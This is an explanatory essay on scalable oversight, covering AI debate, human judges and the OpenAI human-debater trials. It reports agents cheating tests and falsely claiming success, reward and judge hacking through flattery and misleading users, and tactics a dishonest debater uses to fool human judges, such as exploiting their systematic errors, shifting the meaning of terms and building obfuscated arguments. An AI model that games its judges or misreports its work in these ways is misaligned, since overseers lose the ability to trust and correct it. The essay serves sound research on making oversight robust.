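# Human data and the gap between theory and practice in scalable oversight

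## What scalable oversight is and what counts as human data

Scalable oversight is a family of methods in which people use AI systems to help them supervise AI work they could not reliably judge alone. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call it amplified oversight in *Human-AI complementarity*, which is the usual name at Google DeepMind. Most of these methods are protocols, meaning fixed sets of rules about who speaks, who sees what, who decides and what happens to the verdict. The person or AI model that gives the verdict is called the judge.

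Suppose a company gives an AI agent two weeks to find out whether a new training method makes chatbots more honest. The agent writes the code, builds the tests, runs several hundred experiments and hands in a forty-page report concluding that the method works. A human rater with half an hour to score the report can tell whether it reads well, whether the charts match the text and perhaps whether a number looks odd. But the mistakes that would invalidate its conclusion are probably in the choice of tests, the runs the agent discarded or the way it counted ambiguous replies.

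Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, separate crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where it is hard to specify what makes an output good. Fuzzy tasks cause problems when human judgement of them is systematically flawed, and the authors argue that AI safety research includes many such tasks. Otherwise fuzziness does little harm, since anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say how. Even a job that looks crisp, such as testing a model for bad behaviour, involves choosing which behaviours to look for and how to read a transcript. Some of an agent's mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. In their example, an agent builds a test for hidden goals and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model being tested.

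Agents sometimes submit bad work and report it as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those conditions are extreme and both models now have successors, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect that to change as tasks get harder to verify.

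Cost matters as much as difficulty. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand most single actions of an AI system if they spent long enough on each. But an agent takes a great many actions, and a project has to set a budget of human labour for each one. To review one change to a code base, a person has to know what the change was for, how the surrounding code works and what the agent's own tests cover. An expert with another two weeks could find out a lot about the honesty project, but no company will pay for that every time. A task is therefore hard to verify if no program can reliably mark its result right or wrong and no person can do so at an acceptable cost.

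### How ratings become rewards

Bad ratings do lasting damage because developers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the first model, through repeated trial and error, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the outputs and supplies the reward. Current training often includes one or the other, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but human labels are expensive and often predate the training run, while machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

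Either way, the reward measures approval, so when approval and quality differ, training pushes the model towards approval. This leads to reward hacking, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model learning to exploit systematic errors in the reward signal. Models typically learn to flatter, brag and mislead the user, because judges tend to reward these behaviours by mistake. A coding agent may learn to get past the tests by any means, including ones that defeat the user's purpose. The team's blog post of the same title notes that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. When a model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right, researchers call this form of reward hacking "judge hacking".

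Raters' random errors mostly cancel out over many ratings, but systematic errors recur on the same kinds of question, so collecting more ratings does not average them away. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists suspected causes that include idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. If the raters in the honesty project reliably prefer confident conclusions, an agent trained on their scores will learn to write them regardless of what the experiments found.

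Some indirect evidence suggests that plain ratings will stop working as models improve. Leike's (2024) talk on work at OpenAI, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described experiments in which a small model labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger model clearly outperformed its teacher on standard language tasks, but only barely on reward modelling, the task that matters for RLHF. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but conceded that he was reasoning by analogy, because people are not small models. He also thought that hired raters could, at the time, usually tell a good chatbot response from a bad one.

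### The main protocols

Most protocols rest on a bet that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that AI help can make evaluating easier still.

In critique, the simplest scalable oversight method, an AI critic reads another system's work before the judge does and points out flaws. In the honesty project, the critic might point to the line of code where the agent discards failed runs. The rater could need a day to find that line alone, but might confirm the problem in minutes once the critic has pointed it out.

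Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. In training, one side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning whenever neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

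In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent argues back. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline, and experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues use this arrangement to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell right from wrong, and they admit that it is probably an easy baseline to beat. A stricter test is whether judges do better with the protocol than alone. Consultancy is also worth studying for its own sake because it resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

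Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling both break a task into parts that people can judge. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), in iterated amplification a person splits a complex task into easier pieces and gives them to weaker AI systems, so that together they can do more than the person could alone. Developers then train a new model to match the team's performance, and that model becomes the assistant for the next round. Recursive reward modelling applies the idea to evaluation. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people train reward models on work they can judge, and the resulting AI systems help evaluate harder work, which yields successively more capable reward models. For the honesty project, one assistant might check the code and another the statistics, leaving the rater to judge their reports.

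Bowkis and colleagues doubt that recursive reward modelling or debate will cope with research, because neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share their errors. Ten experiments that all depend on one faulty measure of honesty are not ten independent confirmations, and a rater who approves them one at a time may never notice the shared flaw.

### The gap between theory and practice

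Theorists usually represent the human judge as an oracle, a device that answers any question put to it. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the oracle is a function O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}. It takes a question encoded as a string of n zeros and ones and returns the human verdict as a single 0 or 1. The aim is to solve large classes of problems with few calls to this function, because human time is typically among the most expensive resources, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Proofs that use this model show that an honest debater can win while the judge inspects only a small part of the argument, provided the judge behaves as the model assumes.

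*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* loosens this assumption by defining the oracle as H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. The same question may then get different answers on different occasions. Asking it repeatedly removes this noise, but not an error that most people share.

Real judges depart from the oracle in other ways too. Formal analyses of debate treat the verifier as an efficient algorithm that consults a person a few times, but in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* the person is the verifier and may carry out a check wrongly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. A judge could reach the right verdict and still misunderstand the surrounding issues.

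Theory shows what follows if judges behave in a certain way, but whether people do behave that way has to be tested in practice. The alignment team at UK AISI wants proofs of the form "given enough resources, the system will meet its specification", and it counts the quality of human data among those resources. One open problem the team lists is how to design the process by which people rule on disputed claims during training. In September 2026, the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still rated the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. That gives too little credit to a fair number of experiments, though few of them had many human judges.

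Some doubt that people need to stay involved at all. In reply to Bridgers and colleagues, one commenter argued that an AI system good at prediction could forecast what a committee of people would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the forecast was accurate without some human input to check it against. Their objection seems hard to refute, at least when it comes to testing a protocol.

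Most recent experiments nevertheless use an AI model instead of a human as the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave lower cost and faster iteration as the reasons. Their study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls, far more than any panel of volunteers could supply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of judge and analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. The two kinds responded differently to debate, so results from AI judges may not hold for people.

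### The kinds of human data

Human data means records of human judgement. Which records an experimenter keeps decides what the experiment can show.

The most common type of record is the verdict. Carro and colleagues asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, for instance whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market or was exploratory research. With enough verdicts, researchers can measure how often judges are right under one protocol and whether another protocol does better.

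That calculation needs ground truth, the correct answer, which the experimenters know and the judge does not. A program can supply it for code and logic puzzles, so *When does debate help a weak judge?* uses such puzzles, although the long-term interest is in research proposals and long agent work. In other domains, establishing the correct answer takes experts. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements themselves and acknowledge the lack of verification by domain experts as a limitation. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts check long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Expert answers let an experimenter test whether non-experts with AI help can match experts. Leike objects that this cannot continue forever, because at some point there will be no better-informed person to hire.

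A judge may also give the right verdict because they already knew the answer. Experimenters can account for this by recording what judges believe before the debate. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to start with the wrong answer to the question about 1970s policy. Carro and colleagues arranged for roughly half their judges to start from a false general belief like this. Experimenters can then count how many judges switch from a wrong answer to the right one after a debate, and how many switch from right to wrong.

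The same participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. Comparing these ratings with their accuracy shows whether judges know when they are likely to be right. If they do, developers could give more weight in training to confident verdicts, or less to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. AISI lists both as open questions.

When the errors in a flawed solution are marked, researchers can check whether a judge who rejected it saw what was wrong. Recchia and colleagues observe that most studies have stopped at right-or-wrong decisions, because accurate error labels are slow and expensive to produce. Their surgery set alone has expert labels on 2,282 sentences that passed their reliability check. One of their coding sets consists of arguments that reach the right conclusion about a program but misidentify its errors. Researchers can use labels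 like these to tell apart two explanations for a fall in accuracy on harder questions. Judges may find the debates harder to follow, or debaters may be making specious points because the truth no longer gives them an advantage. Planting errors is cheaper than labeling existing ones. Leike's team had people insert a bug into code written by ChatGPT and write down what it was, though he warned that planted flaws are hard to make natural.

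Finally, human data includes records of how a judge worked, such as the time spent, the questions asked and the advice taken or ignored. In another OpenAI experiment that Leike described, people had 45 seconds to check the solution to a school mathematics problem. As the model was trained to make its solutions easier to check, the checkers became both faster and more accurate, but their verdicts alone would not have shown the gain in speed. AISI wants to know whether raters ignore AI assistance or follow it even when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. A rater who accepts bad advice within ten seconds may give the same wrong verdict as one who reads carefully for an hour, but more time might help only the hurried rater.

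## What the theory promises and what it assumes about human judges

Debate, as proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds for a given judge and kind of question, training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. The paper proves a mathematical version of the claim, in which an algorithm replaces the human judge, and leaves the question of whether it holds for people to experiment.

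### Why a short debate can settle a long question

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the informal example of choosing a holiday. Alice opens with Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees that nothing more they could say would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. Each debater therefore has to open with the answer that survives the strongest replies. The judge sees only one line of argument from the huge tree of arguments the debaters could have made.

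Their mathematical example is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how such a tree works. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15, and the judge has time to test only one number. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. She must then split her count for that half the same way.

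| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge now tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. Her numbers had to add up at every level, so a false total forced her to give a false count for at least one half each time, down to a single number. If she had said six, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The judge did four additions and one test. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a count over about a million numbers takes twenty rounds.

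Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, generalises this. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer by itself. NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check the evidence for a yes, just as a finished sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. Irving and colleagues compare P to training on human demonstrations and NP to training on human ratings, where a person only has to recognise good work.

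Debate goes further. In a debate of two moves, the answer is yes if Alice can find a statement x such that the judge still accepts her case whatever reply y Bob makes. With more moves the pattern becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question, H is the judge, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this formula captures the class PSPACE. It contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit is in PSPACE, and so is the exact count of primes. The 2018 theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer.

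A mathematician can choose a judge to suit the problem, but a developer has to work with the people available. Irving and colleagues themselves called the complexity arguments "analogies only". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any study of scalable oversight should put learning at the centre, and cautions against concluding from the theorem alone that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. Even if a winning honest strategy exists, training may never find it.

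The judge in the 2018 paper's only formal experiment was an image classifier, not a human, and it had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of images if the liar had to name a single false digit in advance, but on only 74.4% if the liar could adapt. The team also built a game for people, in which the judge decides whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog and each debater may reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but they had only played informally and gave no figures.

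### What a debate costs the honest side and the judge

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest debater may have to simulate another AI system for an exponential number of steps. No real system could do that, so honesty might be the best strategy in theory but unachievable in training.

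The original scheme also works only for deterministic systems, which always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose Alice has to report a typical run of 1,000 coin tosses and reports 1,000 heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a false one, but the run as a whole is far from typical. The 2023 protocols cover systems that behave randomly, and they ensure that the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many.

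The 2026 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues turns to the judge's side of the bill. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when one side plays honestly. They keep this number low through cross-examination. Alice writes out her entire computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Bob either accepts it or gives the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, then looks up that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the cost is at most

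log₂(s) + 3

bits. A computation of 1,024 gates costs 13 bits, and doubling its size adds one more. Nor can any protocol do much better, because a judge needs at least log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on every one of the question's n bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read brings no real saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the cost for a question of a million bits at around 20 queries. That is close to the minimum. By their formula, a circuit with n³ gates could take about 63, which is still remarkably few.

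But bits are a poor measure of human effort. The transcript may be as long as the whole computation, and someone who reads three bits of it may need a day's background reading to know what they mean. The proof again assumes debaters of unlimited power. It also ends in a check on a logic gate, which requires no human judgement. The paper lists as an open problem how the count would change if the judge had to consult people about their values.

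### Where people come in

In models that include people, a person is only one part of the judge. A program enforces the rules and combines the results, and it queries the human oracle only on questions that no program can settle. The computation is typically a tree, with these questions at its leaves.

The honesty project would have a tree of this kind. Its root is the question of whether the new training method makes chatbots more honest, and one branch concerns how many of the chatbot's replies were evasive. If the debaters disagree about the total, they can narrow the dispute to one batch of replies and then to one reply, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. The program does the counting, but a person has to judge whether that last reply was evasive. The proofs cover everything above the leaves and assume that the answers at the leaves are good enough.

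Expecting good answers from human judges may be asking a lot. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. If both debaters accept the premises and one of them rejects the conclusion, a judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this debater is wrong. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this. They asked whether people are good at checking logic full of words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

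The rules can also go against a judge's instincts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes earlier theory as designing rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should evaluate their arguments. A person may not follow that specification as exactly as a program would. For example, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, because otherwise the two sides would have to work through the whole tree of arguments. Suppose Bob makes one moving point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. Bob should lose, but the judge may well still believe the moving point. The rule is especially awkward when a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence. Debaters could state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if its strength is overstated. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments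 before anyone relied on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

The length of a debate is another difficulty. In theory, a judge who can follow only three statements at a time can still decide a debate of a hundred statements, just as a novice can referee Go by checking each move against the rules and adding up the score. Real judges may make more mistakes when they never see the whole debate. They may also accept whatever agrees with their existing beliefs. The 2018 paper suggests majority votes among several judges as one possible remedy for this bias.

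Human trials could test all of this, in some cases quite cheaply. Experimenters can ask judges for their opinion after each statement to see whether it settles, and if the last statement still changes a judge's mind, the debate has not worked.

### A judge who is right 99% of the time

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them sound, and human judges would wrongly call ten of them faulty. A developer audits the judges by comparing their verdicts on a random sample of steps with the truth, and correctly finds that they are 99% accurate.

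Suppose an honest debater presents the argument, and a dishonest critic may challenge one step. If the critic picks at random, the honest side wins 99 times in 100. If the critic knows which ten steps the judge gets wrong, it challenges one of them, the judge rejects a sound step, and the honest side loses every time. The audit would give the same result in both cases.

The critic doesn't need to understand why people misjudge those steps. Training rewards successful challenges, so a critic that tries enough of them will come to favour the ones that work. This is judge hacking, and a dishonest debater defending a false argument can also do it by putting the flaw in a step that people wrongly accept. Debate's efficiency makes this worse, because a judge who looks at only one step can't correct a mistake by checking another.

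More accurate judges help less than one might expect. If judges are right about 99% of steps and their errors are independent, the chance that a 1,000-step argument contains no misjudged steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance rises to only 37% with 99.9% accuracy and to 90% with 99.99% accuracy.

Whether the errors are systematic matters more. If each rater errs only by chance, 1% of the time, a majority of five will get any given step wrong about once in 100,000 times, and the critic will have no predictable mistakes to exploit. Average accuracy doesn't capture this difference, so developers need to know how often judges are right about the questions a determined opponent would pick, and whether different judges make the same mistakes.

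The same problem affects guarantees that allow for human error from the start. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each application. Researchers could estimate them in trials with people, but the estimates may be far too low if the trial uses random claims and the AI system later chooses which claims to make.

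A debater may also be able to create new errors. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when those experts chose the topic, researched it in advance and could earn a £1,000 bonus. Most of the advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human reply speed and message length.

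These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up closer to the truth, and in a debate the judge also hears from an equally persuasive opponent. The experiments therefore don't show that debate fails, but they lend some support to Irving and colleagues' 2018 argument for keeping statements short so that no single one could manipulate the judge.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

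In 2025 UK AISI's alignment team proposed a way to tolerate systematic human error. They assume that the human oracle has at most an ε chance of wrongly answering a question drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions it gets wrong.

The protocol then lets Bob, who is trying to defeat Alice's claim, override some of the human answers. Before the debate, he fixes a rule R that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever a person is asked a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes. If Alice's case depends on answers that people got wrong, Bob can correct them, so she can't win by relying on the judges' mistakes. When the debaters have unlimited power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that withstands errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

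In the 1,000-step example, an ε of 1% lets Bob overturn ten answers. If Alice's argument is a single chain that needs every step, he can defeat it by overturning one, even though she is right. To win, she needs more than ten independent routes to her conclusion, each sufficient by itself, and more still if the raters' own mistakes spoil others. Many true claims won't have that kind of support. If Alice can establish neither a claim nor its opposite, the protocol can return a verdict of uncertain, which is much better than a confident mistake.

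R would be far too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question, so the team suggests replacing it with a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. The program queries Cliff about whether to mark a question and resets him to the same state each time, so that he can't change his answers. It also tests him on samples from μ to make sure he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which the team acknowledges is a weakness.

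The largest remaining assumption is about μ, which could describe either the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters bring to the leaves. The two may be very different. If people misjudge 10,000 out of a million ordinary questions, their error rate is 1%, but debaters could learn to steer every dispute into those 10,000, where the judges are always wrong. Taking μ from the debaters' behaviour is safer, and developers can observe that behaviour directly. But developers would still have to assume that people are right about all but a fraction ε of the strange questions debaters choose.

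Readers of the proposal raised two objections. One was that it's unclear how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with. The team replied that larger groups with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers, and that when they can't, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little. The team admitted that this second option isn't great. It would also mean setting the safety margin according to what keeps the protocol useful.

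The other objection seems harder to answer. If μ covers a vast range of questions, the questions relevant to any one claim make up a tiny fraction of it. Bob could then mark all of them, and Alice could win only if she could prove her claim without human help. A narrower μ would prevent this, but someone would have to justify the choice.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) argues that debate would solve outer alignment given exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Outer alignment means that training rewards the behaviour the developers want.

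Only human data can test the last of these conditions directly. A trial can show how often people judge the leaves of the debate tree correctly, whether they make the same errors, and whether debaters can find those errors.

Human data can show that obfuscated arguments are a problem and whether a remedy works, but someone has to invent the remedy first. OpenAI found the problem in trials with human debaters, and theorists later revised the protocol to deal with it.

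Human data can do little to provide exploration guarantees, which are assurances that the models try a wide enough range of moves in training. These matter because a model can't learn an honest rebuttal that it never attempts. Training may also never converge. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and wins. Human judges might notice the lies, but collecting more verdicts wouldn't by itself break the cycle.

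People who have worked on the problem for years still disagree about how hard it is. *Transcript*, posted by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), contains the text of a 90-minute exchange at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky expected aligning a superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, a sound protocol might not be enough, because some institution would have to recruit the judges, test them and act on the results.

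Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence. His disagreement doesn't rest on a finished proof. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent model, even in a toy setting, and that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale."

He also said that experiments with current models don't reach the conditions the theory describes. Models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. Even counting the primes among a million numbers would take twenty rounds. For now, trials with human debaters may be the better way to study long arguments.

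## OpenAI's trials with human debaters, and the protocol revised because of them

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued for using human debaters in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), when no AI system could yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language. They argued that whether people are good enough judges is a question about people, so researchers could study it without waiting for better AI. Two people can play the debaters, one honest and one lying, in front of a human judge. OpenAI ran trials of this kind in 2019 and 2020. Researchers found two ways for a liar to win and changed the protocol in response to both.

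Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Seeing honest debaters usually win wouldn't settle this, because a liar may learn to beat them with practice. They guessed that debate would correct a judge's biases if the judge's ability was above some threshold and worsen them otherwise, but they admitted that this was only an intuition.

The researchers also saw that trials with human debaters could mislead. In the game with the hidden photograph, the judge could ask each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar would stumble, but an AI system might not. More generally, people may be bad at lying, so honest debaters could win only because their opponents lied poorly.

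Their own informal debates on theoretical computer science went wrong in a different way. In one, a lay judge who was present throughout misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The judge had said little, so the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions at any point, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater.

### Physics questions and evasive liars

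*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the trials their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that debaters understood well and that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. It had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed the right answer but none of the debaters could explain it.

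Team members and paid contractors played the debaters. At first they wrote free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read the transcripts and gave verdicts. The team planned to compare these verdicts with the workers' guesses before reading anything, and with their answers after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team brought in better judges who could question the debaters. It found that even very smart and motivated people who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Later it screened online workers with a short test, accepting those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful people who weren't physics experts.

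The team dropped the statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on each debate. If honesty has the built-in advantage that the theory describes, judges should rarely be wrong. This fixed target was also quick to check, so the team could run some debates, work out how the liar had won, change the rules and try again. The team published no success rates, so the trials can show that a trick works but not how often.

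The earliest trick dishonest debaters used was to evade questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The liar pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the liar had answered.

The team replaced free text with structured rounds. Each debater makes a case of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters total, and then objects to the other's case. The debaters can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The dispute narrows each round, as in the prime-counting example, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Judges are to assume that one debater is completely honest, so that a single proven lie decides the debate.

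More problems and more rules followed, most of which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, set out in December 2020.

| Problem in the trials | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The liar dodges questions | Structured rounds, each about one disputed claim |
| The liar's claims are true but suggest a false conclusion | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| The liar shifts the meaning of a term | Cross-examination |
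| The liar keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next dispute costs a debater some of their score |
| The liar exaggerates how certain a claim is | Scores that penalise overconfidence |

To illustrate the last of these, suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever estimate turned out closer, the liar wins 98 times in 100. If each debater's score is instead the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the liar gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two, and so scores lower on average.

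### Winning by ambiguous language

Narrowing a debate to one short claim also made it easier to mislead the judge with a loosely defined term. A debater can seldom define a term precisely in 250 characters, especially one the judge has never seen. Barnes and colleagues give the example of an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The liar argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and water spills over the edge. But a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the escaping air weighs almost nothing, so the water level stays the same.

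The liar's argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses. If the honest debater objects that the displacement hasn't increased, the liar says that the iceberg is just the ice, and more ice is under water now. If the honest debater objects that the water won't spill, the liar says that the iceberg is the ice and the air together, and an increase in their total displacement would raise the water. Each reply is correct by itself, but no single meaning makes both steps of the argument true. Explaining this within the character limit didn't work reliably in practice. The judge can't simply punish vagueness either, because honest debaters are sometimes vague too.

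Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater commit to one meaning before learning which step is under attack. With AI debaters, a program saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a claim. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the debate since then, and show the judge its answer. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the displacement refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together.

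- If the copy says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water.
- If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increased.
- If its answers vary or it won't choose, the honest debater quotes them to the judge as evidence of bad faith.

Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. In theory, with debaters of unlimited computing power, it also extends the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose supporting evidence may be exponentially long.

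The researchers could not save copies of human debaters, so they devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may return to the round in which the disputed term first appeared and replay the debate from there, which works only if both sides act in good faith. In another, people debate in teams of two, and a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed claim answers the question. This gives debaters a reason to write down exactly what they mean as they go.

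The team found cross-examination promising in several debates but published no measurements of its effect. AISI points out that later human trials, such as the one Julian Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, didn't use it, and asks researchers to check whether they can replicate the benefit.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who can find the flaw in the liar's argument. Barnes found a harder case while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would therefore go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was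 wrong but couldn't identify the false step.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, a liar could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They explained the method with an example from formal logic.

Suppose the liar has to defend a false statement F. The liar picks another statement, A, which is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true by the rules of logic. So exactly one claim is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which.

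The liar then defends each claim in the same way, with two new claims that nobody is sure about. That gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

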